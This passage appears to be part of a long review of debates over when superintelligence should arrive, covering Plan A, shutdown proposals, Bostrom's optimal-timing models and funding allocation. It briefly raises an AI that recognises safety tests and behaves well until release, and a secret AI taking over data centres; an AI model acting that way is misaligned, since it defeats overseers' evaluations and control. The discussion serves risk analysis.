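They don't expect governments to follow their advice. Every author who gave estimates rated Plan D the most likely path, or tied for most likely. They put the odds of Plan A at 3–15%, though 80,000 Hours reports 5–20%, perhaps because that range also covers similar deals. If they are right about the default date, superintelligence would almost never arrive as late as 2040 unless somebody slowed it down. A forecaster who expects AI to be hard to build would picture quite different worlds for the same arrival date,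 but might estimate the same risk as they do.

### Why not stop completely?

A full shutdown could delay superintelligence for longer than Plan A. The authors take the idea seriously and think it might even be better, but they expect a shutdown to break down. Alexander points to arms control. Russia suspended the New START treaty in 2023 and it expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The authors give their own deal even odds of failing or seriously weakening by 2040. If the yearly chance of failure stayed constant, a deal that began in 2029 would have only about a 15% chance of surviving for thirty years.

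A shutdown might also leave the world less prepared when it ended, because alignment researchers would have had no new systems to study. The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok made a related objection to pauses in general, asking what anyone could have learned about making Anthropic's Mythos model safe if AI development had paused in 2023. Thomas Larsen, Plan A's lead author, replied that the plan would scale AI up quickly to the level of top experts and only then pause.

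Hidden chips and better algorithms also become more dangerous over time. Alexander reports the team's calculation that a country hiding 1.5% of its computing power would need more than a decade to turn it into a decisive advantage. In the Plan S scenario, AI research becomes taboo and progress runs at no more than a tenth of its old pace. Even at a tenth of the old pace, thirty years would bring as much algorithmic progress as three years did before.

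*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the authors' test for choosing between a shutdown and Plan A. Under this test, people should prefer a shutdown if they think the deal would be stable and that building more capable AI early in the deal would help little or be too risky. They should prefer Plan A if they think the deal would be unstable and that more capable AI would be safe and useful for research.

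Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) take a different view of what AI would contribute. They think an early AGI might be unable to solve alignment, and that a more capable one would be more dangerous to rely on. They propose a halt that could last for decades. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but that governments should prepare for a much longer one because nobody knows how hard the problem is. They would lift the restrictions after years of successful alignment research, once experts agreed that the methods would work on superintelligence.

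Their agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what they estimate DeepSeek used for its R1 model. It would monitor runs above 10²² operations and any group of more than sixteen top-end chips (sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025). It would also restrict research into better algorithms. Without that restriction, if algorithms kept improving at the historical rate of about threefold a year, in ten years a run at the legal limit could accomplish what takes about 6 × 10²⁸ operations today, and monitors would eventually have to watch ordinary computers.

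This is the strongest reason to think that a compute cap alone would delay AI only for a limited time. But it assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the old pace without larger training runs. A commenter on the *AI 2040* announcement thought about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. Another commenter thought that restricting the supply of computing power while letting algorithms improve could delay AI by 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. Plan A does nearly the reverse, slowing algorithms while chips accumulate, which is why Davidson worries that those chips could make later progress very fast.

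Davidson's objection also concerns political will. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, he warns that the threat to destroy chips would restrain both countries only while both remained convinced that a fast takeoff was too dangerous. Presidents change, and public support for a slowdown could fade. A long shutdown would have to sustain political will for longer, though if it had stopped chip production, there would be fewer chips to use when it failed.

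Another commenter suggested going further by destroying chip factories and their equipment. If the agreement then collapsed, countries might need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train advanced AI again, which would give them time to negotiate another agreement. Kokotajlo thought this might be as good as Plan A or better. But a secret project with 100,000 chips would have a larger advantage in a world with few other chips, and could keep improving its algorithms while countries negotiated. The commenter replied that such chips probably fail after about five years of use, and that a secret AI would find few robots or data centres to take over.

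They also disagreed about whether the world would improve during a delay. The commenter hoped that after a century the great powers might get along as well as France and Germany do now. Others wanted to use the time to make people more intelligent, for example through genetic engineering, so that wiser people could decide how to build superintelligence. Kokotajlo doubted that the whole population could become much more intelligent in less than about forty years, and noted that many of the people racing to build superintelligence are already very intelligent.

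MIRI's Nate Soares sees some value in Plan A, though he doubts it would work as written. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes Soares's prediction that people working with AIs on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. But he thinks the attempt might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to a shutdown, which he thinks has a chance.

### If superintelligence isn't near

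Other critics reject the premise that superintelligence will come soon unless governments stop it. The journalist Timothy Lee finds the scenario so implausible that he struggled to say where to start. The writer Ramez Naam thinks steeply diminishing returns make a software-driven explosion in capability improbable. He also thinks controls on chips and research would likely lead to authoritarian government. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute doubts the scenario's forecast that the American economy could grow by about 50% in one year, though slower growth wouldn't by itself make superintelligence safer.

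If these critics are right about timing, a deal that ends in 2040 might not delay superintelligence at all, but it would still impose inspections, restrict research and hold back useful technology. Mowshowitz, who expects superintelligence soon, agrees that adopting Plan A would be a very large mistake if superintelligence would not arrive before 2050 even without it.

The faster progress that METR found at Anthropic is evidence against the most confident of these doubts, but it doesn't refute Naam's more specific objection. Research could go twice as fast for a while, with help from AI and a growing supply of chips, and still run into diminishing returns before reaching superintelligence.

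Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, doesn't know which side is right about timing. He suggested that both sides agree in advance on events that would justify a slowdown, such as an engineered pandemic or unemployment above 25%. Both could accept this, because people who doubt the danger expect none of these events to happen and people who fear it expect several. Mowshowitz liked the idea in theory but doubted that anyone would honour such an agreement, because people have often kept going after events they had once called obvious red lines.

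## What arrival date do models of the trade-off recommend?

The best length for a delay depends on how much safer it makes AI and on what could go wrong during the wait. Several researchers have tried to calculate the best date to launch superintelligence. They assume that the risk of launching it falls as research continues, that some other danger builds up every year until the launch, and that somebody can choose the date.

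### A year of research against a year of exposure

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese compared two kinds of risk. Transition risk is the one-off risk of launching superintelligence. Background risk, such as the risk of nuclear war, builds up while the world waits for an aligned superintelligence to reduce it.

McAleese guessed that a superintelligence launched in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower this by about one percentage point. At that rate, alignment would take fifty years to solve. He used Toby Ord's estimates from *The Precipice* (2020) for the background risks.

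| Background risk | Chance of existential catastrophe per century | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural causes | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% |
| Engineered pandemics and other new technologies, except AI | about 8% | about 0.08% |

Without the new technologies but with other environmental damage included, the total risk is about 0.003% a year. A year of alignment research lowers risk by roughly 300 times that amount. McAleese thought that if these were the only other dangers, humanity could wait a thousand years without accumulating much risk.

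New technologies are a stronger reason to hurry. Spread evenly over the century, their risk adds about 0.08 points a year, still only a twelfth of the gain from research. But the risk may jump each time someone invents a dangerous technology, and superintelligence would help most if it arrived before the worst of these inventions. McAleese preferred to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones rather than rush AI.

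He called his inputs very uncertain, but argued that an estimate within a factor of ten was good enough because the risks differ so much in size. That is true of the comparison with nuclear war but not of the one with new technologies, where the two sides nearly balance if a year of research gains only a tenth of a point.

### When to stop waiting

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes a minimal model that Binder published in 2021, which turns this comparison into a rule. The goal is to maximise the chance that humanity survives both the wait and the launch. If *h* is the background risk per year and *r*(*t*) is the transition risk of launching after *t* years, that chance is

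e^(−*ht*) × (1 − *r*(*t*))

Suppose research removes a constant fraction of the remaining risk each year, so that *r*(*t*) = *r*₀e^(−*kt*). Waiting a little longer raises the chance of surviving the launch at a proportional rate of *kr* / (1 − *r*) a year, and lowers the chance of getting that far at a rate of *h*. Waiting pays as long as the gain is larger than the loss. The best time to launch is when they are equal:

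*kr* / (1 − *r*) = *h*, so *r*\* = *h* / (*h* + *k*)

People should launch once the transition risk has fallen to *r*\*. If it starts above that level, the wait is

*t*\* = ln(*r*₀ / *r*\*) / *k*

The table gives the results for a starting risk of 50% that falls by 5% a year.

| What counts as background risk | *h* per year | Risk at launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, nuclear and environmental catastrophes | 0.003% | 0.06% | 135 years |
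| The same, plus new technologies | about 0.1% | 2% | 65 years |
| Catastrophes in a far more dangerous world | 1% | 17% | 22 years |
| An average person's own death | 2.5% | 33% | 8 years |

In this example, two people who agree completely about AI can still disagree about when to launch it. Someone who wants humanity to survive should wait 65 years, while someone who only wants to live as long as possible should wait about eight.

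A government that fears losing a war is in a similar position, because the danger to itself is greater than the danger to humanity. By its own standards, it should launch AI at a higher risk. A new safety technique could then do harm by making AI safe enough for that government to launch but still too risky for everyone else, unless the government would have launched later anyway.

The rule's recommendation is strange when research achieves nothing. If *k* is zero, *r*\* is 100%, so people should launch immediately however dangerous the AI is. This is because, in the model, a constant background risk will eventually destroy humanity, and only superintelligence can stop it.

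### Bostrom's surgery

Bostrom counts ordinary deaths as the background risk. In his working paper, he takes a person-affecting stance, considering only the interests of people who already exist. About 170,000 of them die every day, and he hopes superintelligence could cure ageing and disease. He therefore compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette.

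His simplest model offers a choice between launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. After a successful launch, everyone would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, for an average of about 1,400 more years. After a failed launch, everyone dies at once. If the chance of failure is *x*, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

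This is true for any *x* below about 97%. The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only twenty years to the average life, the threshold would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

Even when launching now is better than never launching, waiting a few years may be better still. Bostrom's next model allows for this. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40, or 2.5%) and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). To maximise life expectancy, people should launch when the risk has fallen to

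*p*\* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *k*)

This is almost the same as Binder's rule, with personal death in place of extinction. If research removes a fraction *g* of the risk each year, *k* is −ln(1 − *g*). Some of the resulting waits are:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
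| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 6 months | 10 months | 12 months | 1.1 years |

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, waiting gains so little that people should accept any risk up to 69%, so with a starting risk of 50% they should launch immediately. If it falls by 90% a year, they should wait until it is about 1%, which takes less than two years. For a starting risk of 50%, the longest wait is just under ten years, when the risk falls by about 8% a year.

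### What the answer is sensitive to

Bostrom then adds three features to the model one at a time. He discounts the future by 3% a year, makes life after a successful launch twice as good, and makes each extra year of life worth slightly less than the one before. The table shows the results after each change for a starting risk of 50%.

| Model | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
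|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy only | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| With discounting | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| With better life as well | Launch now | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| With diminishing value as well | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

Discounting the future makes the distant centuries that superintelligence might give people count for less, which favors a later launch. A better life after the launch favors an earlier one. Neither changes the best date much if safety research is fast, but if it is slow, the date can move by almost three decades depending on how much people discount the future, and reasonable people differ on that.

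The risk that remains at launch can be very high. In the last of these models, the remaining risk is 48% if risk falls by 1% a year, 21% if it falls by 10% a year, and 4% if it falls by 50% a year.

The best date also differs between people. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the life-expectancy formula gives a wait of about four months for someone with ten years left to live, and nearly thirteen years for someone with sixty. Bostrom notes that people who are old, ill or poor generally have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. Giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore make the best date earlier.

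Bostrom's assumed death rate of 2.5% a year overstates how many people would die during a short delay. That rate gives an average of 40 remaining years of life only if people die at the same rate at every age, but most deaths come late in life. The 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites amount to about 0.75% of the world's population a year. At that rate, about 7% of the people alive today would die during a ten-year delay, compared with 22% under his assumption.

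With a rate of 0.75%, the formula gives a wait of about 20 years for the case where he gets 9.4 years. That is probably too long, because today's population would age during the wait and die at a higher rate. The right answer to his own question seems to lie between 9.4 and 20 years.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

The models so far assume that somebody could launch superintelligence today and that research always progresses at the same rate. Bostrom drops both assumptions by dividing the time before launch into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until AGI is technically possible, and Phase 2 is a deliberate pause between that moment and full deployment.

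He expects safety research to speed up sharply at the start of Phase 2, when researchers can study the actual system and use it to help them. They would then run out of easy problems. This is a version of the final-window view of alignment research discussed earlier. Four of his eight scenarios use the following rates, and the other four differ by assuming progress of 10% a year during the five-year stage.

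| Time after AGI becomes possible | Yearly fall in risk | Share of remaining risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| First 0.3 years | 70% | 30% |
| Next year | 25% | 25% |
| Next five years | 5% | 23% |
| After that | 2% | 2% each year |

In one scenario, AGI is five years away and research lowers the risk by 5% a year until then, so a risk of 50% today would fall to 39% by the time AGI is possible. The best pause would then last 1.3 years and leave a risk of about 20%.

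If the decision-maker can also hurry Phase 1, the best plan is to get AGI immediately and still pause for 1.3 years. The launch would come five years earlier and carry a risk of about 26%. The plan is the same, with the same rates, if AGI would otherwise take ten or twenty years. Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He thinks the pause may be easier to control than the date of AGI, which depends on technical difficulty and competition.

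The lengths of these pauses depend mostly on the assumed schedule. Bostrom reports results for 56 cases, combining eight scenarios with seven starting risks, and some pause is best in 44 of them. In 32 of those 44, the pause ends exactly when one of the assumed stages ends, after 0.3, 1.3 or 6.3 years. If the first burst of progress lasted three years instead of about four months, many of the recommended pauses would be much longer.

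In this model, AI can cause a catastrophe only at launch, so hurrying through Phase 1 is also less risky than it might be in practice. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares early and late pauses of the same length when danger is present throughout development. During a late pause, stronger models may make safety research more productive, and the findings have less time to become outdated. But a late pause doesn't protect people from the dangers that come before it, so it is better only if its advantages outweigh that lost protection. Faster research near the end is therefore not enough to justify "slow to berth".

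### A policy instead of a date

A developer with a finished system could test it before deciding how long to wait. In Bostrom's version, the risk at the start of Phase 2 is unknown and equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers run a test whenever their work has cut the risk by another fifth. The chance that the system fails the test equals its true risk at that moment.

The best plan is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing tests and to keep working if it fails. In the scenario with AGI five years away and 5% yearly progress before it, the average pause is about 1.1 years if the true risk was 1% when AGI became possible, 3.1 years if it was 50%, and 5.5 years if it was 99%.

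Testing can lead to more caution or less. In that scenario, it lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, where AGI is available at once and research goes faster in the five-year stage, testing shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15% to 17%. People are still better off by the model's measure, because they wait less when the system is probably safe.

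Bostrom describes these tests as weak because they can't reliably distinguish a risk of 10% from one of 20%. They can still be very informative. If researchers ran one immediately, the average estimate of the risk would move from 50% to about 20% after a pass, or to about 80% after a failure. This depends on dangerous systems failing more often than safe ones. A misaligned AI that recognises a test could behave well until its release, and a run of passes would then make people launch it sooner. Bostrom also warns that tests are useful only if decision-makers are willing to act on bad results.

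### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom says his calculations don't support any particular policy by themselves, partly because nobody can simply pick a date. He lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm.

If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when it would help. If calls for a pause are ignored and no disaster follows, people may take later warnings less seriously. A campaign for a pause could also polarise opinion on AI, radicalise some of its supporters, or lead companies to unite against it and sideline safety researchers.

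Badly written rules could keep safety staff busy with paperwork that doesn't reduce the danger. Development might move to secret projects or less careful countries, and an exemption for national security would move it into the military. Talk of a pause could convince governments that AI is strategically vital and so intensify the race to build it. An international agreement would tempt some countries to cheat and others to accuse them of cheating.

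A pause could also cause a recession, which might make people more hostile to one another. Enforcing it could require so much surveillance that the world drifts towards totalitarianism. During the pause, people would remain exposed to the dangers of existing AI without more advanced systems to help. Chips and algorithms could accumulate and cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ended. The pause might also never end, because there would always be a reason to postpone the launch a little longer.

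A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that many of these are descriptions of failed pauses. A successful one would also stop work on chips and algorithms, and would last until people agreed that AI was safe. That is a fair description of what to aim for, but someone who campaigns for a pause can't be sure it will succeed, so the calculation should include the chance of failure. Bostrom's models also omit that chance, which makes the pauses they recommend look safer than real ones would be.

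Bostrom thinks a pause is least likely to backfire if the leading developer uses its own lead to pause, since this needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. However, American companies lead Chinese ones by only three to seven months on the estimates discussed earlier, and the gaps between American companies are smaller. Even a 1.3-year pause would therefore need an agreement or a law. He thinks the United States and China might manage a limited agreement to suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle. A worldwide ban could last longest, but he thinks it is also the most likely to become permanent.

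### Does the future count?

Most of the criticism of Bostrom's paper concerns what he chose to maximise. In earlier work he argued that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely, because so many people could live in the future. In the new paper he leaves that perspective for later. As a rough guide to its implications, applying Binder's rule from that perspective lengthens the wait in the example above from eight years to 65.

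In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström calls this a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when criticized. Bostrom can always reply that he was only working out the consequences of one moral view. Häggström thinks Bostrom is still responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first, when there may not be time for the other.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, made a related complaint in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He objected that the paper states its conclusions without repeating the moral assumption behind them, such as when it calls surgery "the appropriate analogy". He added that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled humanity's survival on slim chances of immortality.

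Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view may be one part of a sensible moral outlook, though he doesn't regard it as the whole truth. He said that working out the parts separately is normal in philosophy. He also thinks that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving everyone who might ever live. Habryka agreed that governments don't value the two groups equally, but said this is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

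The paper's slogan, "Swift to harbor", can be misleading even if the paper's purpose is legitimate. The slogan is advice, and it follows only if future generations are given very little weight.

One commenter tested how much a small concern for future generations would lengthen the wait. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch for people who care only about their own life expectancy is after eight months, which gives them an expected 1,120 years. If they would give up a tenth of that for the sake of future generations, they could wait eleven years. By the model's formula, the risk at launch would then be about 6% instead of 19%. The same sacrifice added at least four years to every wait in the basic table, and often ten to twenty.

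Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that people alive today care about more than their own healthy years. They also want their children to have good lives, and they don't want the world to end. Bostrom argues that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because grandparents would wait for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren would hurry for their grandparents'. This argument may be right for living relatives, but it doesn't cover a wish for humanity to continue.

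It is unclear how strong that wish is. Häggström guesses that most people would refuse even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. Another commenter cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked in the most straightforward way, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. Neither the guess nor the survey measures the trade in Bostrom's model.

### Who takes the risk?

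Bostrom says in a footnote that the probability of doom could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A commenter objected that, under the simplest model, it would then be acceptable to kill 97% of people so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would find that horrifying, but a 97% chance that everyone dies is arguably worse, because if only 97% of people died, the survivors could rebuild.

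Bostrom answered that the model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not that the risk is acceptable. His later models add considerations such as the diminishing value of extra years. He also sees a moral difference between killing people at random and allowing a technology to develop, even if the expected numbers are the same. Some people object to unequal results as well as unequal chances.

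The commenter replied that the later models differ only in the percentage. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, then under the life-expectancy model the best time to launch is when it reaches 32%, even though waiting a few more decades would bring it close to zero. Bostrom's distinction between killing people and allowing them to die explains why the two deals feel different. But it is also a reason to doubt that we should maximise expected life-years, because the distinction depends on how people die and who is responsible.

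Häggström wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launches superintelligence. He thinks requiring everyone's consent might go too far, since it would amount to a ban. The paper doesn't mention consent. In reply to a similar point from Kulveit, Bostrom said that a patient makes the final decision about surgery but can still benefit from an analysis of the risks. This answers the charge of paternalism, but not the question of how eight billion people should make one decision when those with ten years to live and those with sixty want different dates.

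The same commenter who raised the 97% deal also worried that the launch would never come, because a model that recommends a three-year wait today might recommend three more years when people run it again next year. As long as research is making progress, the risk will be lower by then, and the remaining wait will be two years. Procrastination is a problem only if the people in charge change their minds, which Bostrom thinks could happen if they are always healthy and in no hurry.

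### Missing alternatives

In Binder's and Bostrom's basic models, people can escape background risk only through superintelligence. Several readers objected that ordinary medicine might lengthen lives without superintelligence, or that people could have their bodies frozen in the hope that later technology will revive them.

Bostrom agrees that progress in either field would justify a longer wait. He models a world in which the death rate drops to 1 in 1,400 a year once AGI is possible but before anyone deploys it. With AGI five years away and a starting risk of 50%, this drop lengthens the best pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years. A commenter complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, though he admits it would change the answer considerably. Bostrom replied that longevity research has been slow so far and that AI short of superintelligence may speed it up, which he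 counts as another reason to pause late.

Another reader objected that the models treat death as the worst possible result. A misaligned AI, or an obedient one controlled by cruel people, might keep people alive in misery. If failure in the simplest model means 1,400 years that are as bad as normal years are good, the highest risk of failure at which launching is worthwhile falls from 97% to about 49%.

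### Inputs nobody has measured

The formulas give waits to the nearest month, but most of the numbers that go into them are assumptions.

| Input in Bostrom's paper | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Years left without superintelligence | 40 | World life expectancy minus median age, rounded |
| Years left after a successful launch | 1,400 | Death rate of healthy 20-year-olds, which he assumes everyone would have |
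| Diminishing value of extra years | Mild | Studies of how people value lives of ordinary length |
| Starting risk | 1% to 99% | Assumption |
| Yearly fall in risk | 0% to 99% | Assumption |
| Burst of progress after AGI | 70% a year, then 25% | Assumption |
| Chance of failing a safety test | Equal to the true risk | Assumption |

Bostrom advises readers of the online version not to fixate on the specific numbers. The longest waits go with moderately slow progress, and this pattern is more trustworthy than any single wait. But it assumes research lowers the risk at a steady, known rate. If a delay also brings more racing or a larger stock of unused chips, the risk may stay level or rise.

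Uncertainty about progress can by itself change the recommended date a good deal. If the risk starts at 50% and is certain to fall by 10% a year, the best wait in the life-expectancy model is 9.4 years. If there is only an even chance of that progress, and otherwise none, the best fixed date is 5.6 years away. If people then learn that research is getting nowhere, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately, with a 50% chance that everyone dies. Most people would take that news as a reason to stop and look for another approach, but the model doesn't include that option.

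The risk schedules from Lifland and the Metaculus page can roughly substitute for the missing measurements. Lifland's starts at 60% and falls by about 1% a year, and the Metaculus one starts at 50% and falls by about 8% a year, using the rates worked out earlier. Applying these rates here assumes that time itself causes the fall and that the risk keeps falling at the same rate indefinitely.

| Schedule | Wait if only people alive today count (2.5% a year) | Wait if only humanity's survival counts (0.1% a year) |
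|---|---|---|
| Lifland | Launch now | 174 years |
| Metaculus page | 10 years | 47 years |

Pessimism about alignment research can support either an earlier launch or a very long delay, depending on whose survival counts. If only people alive today count, Lifland's more pessimistic schedule gives an earlier launch than the Metaculus schedule, because most of those people would die before research made much difference. If only humanity's survival counts, Lifland's schedule gives a wait more than three times as long as the Metaculus schedule does.

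## What do separate forecasts hide from someone choosing a strategy?

Few people will get to choose when superintelligence arrives. Most people who want to make it safer face smaller decisions, such as which research to fund, whether to spend money now or save it, and what to study. The best choice often depends on how the risk varies with the arrival date, which separate forecasts of arrival and alignment don't show.

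### Same forecasts, different choices

The three people described earlier all give even odds of early or late AGI and a 30% overall risk of catastrophe. One thinks the risk is the same either way, one thinks it is 50% if AGI arrives early and 10% if it arrives late, and one thinks the reverse.

Suppose a funder can pay for only one of two projects. Project A will be ready soon but suits only today's kind of AI, so it cuts the risk by a tenth if AGI comes early and does nothing if it comes late. Project B matures slowly and cuts the risk by a fifth, but only if AGI comes late. The value of either project is

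drop in overall risk = Σ P(arrival in period) × risk in that period × share of that risk removed

If the risk given early arrival is 50%, project A lowers it by five percentage points. Early arrival has a 50% chance, so the overall risk falls by 2.5 points. The table also shows the effect of a delay that moves ten points of probability from early to late arrival.

| View | Project A | Project B | Delay |
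|---|---|---|---|
| Date makes no difference | −1.5 points | −3 points | 0 |
| Early arrival is worse | −2.5 points | −1 point | −4 points |
| Late arrival is worse | −0.5 points | −5 points | +4 points |

Project A is better only if early arrival is more than twice as dangerous as late arrival, which here means a risk above 40% for early arrival. The separate forecasts are consistent with any early-arrival risk from 0 to 60%.

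If all three options cost the same, the person who fears early arrival should pay for the delay, and the other two should pay for project B. The person who fears late arrival should even be willing to pay to bring AGI forward. That person and the one who fears early arrival could give identical answers to a survey and then spend their money cancelling out each other's work. The figures in the delay column are based on the assumption that the date itself causes the difference in risk, which may be only partly true.

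A funder who thinks the views are equally likely to be right, and is choosing only between the projects, would pick B, which lowers the risk by three points on average. Learning which view is right before choosing would raise the average reduction to 3.5 points.

### What a year of delay is worth

A funder considering a delay also needs to know how quickly safety research reduces the risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* works through a scenario in which development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. A regulator wants to keep the risk below about 1% a month but can delay development by only 12 months before a rival catches up.

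Without further safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the safety limit allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger about 5.8 times. If they used all the company's computing power and were as productive as the scenario assumes, this would take about 17 of the available 30 months. If they were less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy could meet both the safety limit and the deadline.

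One policy is to do safety research first and then develop AI at the original pace. This requires research to be up to about a fifth more productive than that minimum. At that level, the policy would cut the risk from 75% to 8%, and customers would lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. The regulator could know the normal completion date and the 75% risk exactly and still not know whether a year of delay would be enough.

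### Why the median date is a poor target

A project that is ready on the median arrival date will be too late in half of cases. Those cases contain five-sixths of the risk (25 of the 30 points) for someone who thinks early arrival is worse, but only one-sixth for someone who thinks late arrival is worse.

In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney suggests that people who think catastrophe is fairly unlikely overall may expect most of the risk to come from unusually early arrival. Half of that risk might then come from arrival dates before about the 20th percentile of their forecast. In the three-way example, if probability is spread evenly within each period, this halfway point falls at the 30th, 50th or 70th percentile, depending on the view.

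The published risk schedules give less extreme results than Delaney's guess. Lifland's 2022 arrival probabilities put the median arrival date at about 2050. With those probabilities, half of the risk on the Metaculus schedule comes from AGI that arrives before about 2038, the 32nd percentile of arrival dates. On Lifland's own flatter schedule, half comes from AGI that arrives before about 2047. Someone using the Metaculus schedule should therefore worry about arrival dates more than a decade before the median.

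### Where effort makes a difference

The most dangerous period isn't always the one where extra work does the most good. People often assume an S-shaped curve, on which extra preparation achieves little if failure or success is nearly certain, and most when the outcome is in doubt. On the standard logistic curve, a little more preparation lowers the risk by an amount proportional to

risk × (1 − risk)

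If the risk is 50% for early arrival and 10% for late, this gives 0.25 and 0.09, so the same preparation helps nearly three times as much if AGI comes early. A much more pessimistic forecaster might put the risks at 98% and 60%, which gives about 0.02 and 0.24. Preparation then helps about twelve times as much if AGI comes late, even though early arrival is still more dangerous. Delaney calls the first situation "firefighting" and the second "playing to your outs".

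The value of avoiding a catastrophe may also depend on when advanced AI arrives. For Forethought, Mia Taylor and William MacAskill compared worlds where companies fully automate AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045. Taylor estimated that a future without AI takeover would be worth 29% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, and MacAskill estimated 54% more. Their main reason is that a very fast takeoff could let a handful of people seize power. They rate 2045 lower than 2035, mostly because China would be more likely to lead in AI.

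On these numbers, someone who could cut takeover risk by one point in the 2035 world should focus on the 2027 world only if they could cut the risk there by at least about 1.3 to 1.5 points. Taylor and MacAskill admit that they might have ranked the dates differently on another day, but anyone who cares about more than survival needs some estimate like this.

### Dividing work between early and late arrival

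Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared safety work aimed at AI arriving within twenty years with work aimed at the following fifty. He assumed that nobody knows how hard the problem is, so the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the total work. Doubling the work from 10 to 20 researcher-years would then help as much as doubling it from 100 to 200, which makes an extra year of work most valuable where there will be least of it. The comparison is

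value of early work / value of late work = (P(early) / P(late)) × (relevance of early work / relevance of late work) × (total late work / total early work)

Relevance means how useful today's work will be. The median estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were 0.22 for the ratio of probabilities, 1.5 for relevance and 10 for total work, which multiply to about 3.3. By these estimates, early arrival was less than a quarter as likely as later arrival, but work on it was about three times as valuable because far fewer people would have time to contribute.

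That calculation assumes today's work doesn't affect how much others do later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that each problem attracts new work in proportion to the work already done on it. The ratio of past work on the late problem to past work on the early one then replaces the last two terms. The median estimate of this ratio was 3, and 0.22 × 3 is about 0.66, which makes late work about one and a half times as valuable as early work. He thought the truth lay in between and leaned weakly towards more early work.

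The individual estimates varied so widely that, in the first calculation, combining the lowest ones makes late work eight times as valuable as early work, while combining the highest makes early work about 150 times as valuable. The formula also has no term for how dangerous AI would be at each date, so all three people in the earlier example would get the same answer from it.

The inputs have also changed since 2015. The early period ends in 2035, and the median forecast at the 2026 summit was 2033, so for many people in the field the ratio of early to late probability is now at least one. If the other medians were unchanged, the two calculations would give 15 and 3, which both favour early work. But if the field has shifted towards early arrival since 2015, those medians have changed as well. At even odds, the second calculation favours whichever problem has received less work so far.

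### Spend now or save?

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modelled a single funder who can spend money on research, spend it on influence over AI developers, or invest it for later. The funder wants to maximise

∫ P(arrival at *t*) × P(success | arrival at *t*) × e^(−*dt*) d*t*

The integral sums over all dates. The discount rate *d*, set at 2% a year, accounts for other disasters that could make the work useless. The probability of success follows an S-curve that depends on what the funder has bought by each date. The model therefore uses a joint forecast, part of which the funder can change. The table shows roughly what share of its money the funder should spend each year between 2022 and 2030.

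| Median arrival date | Safety is easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 6–8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5–9% |

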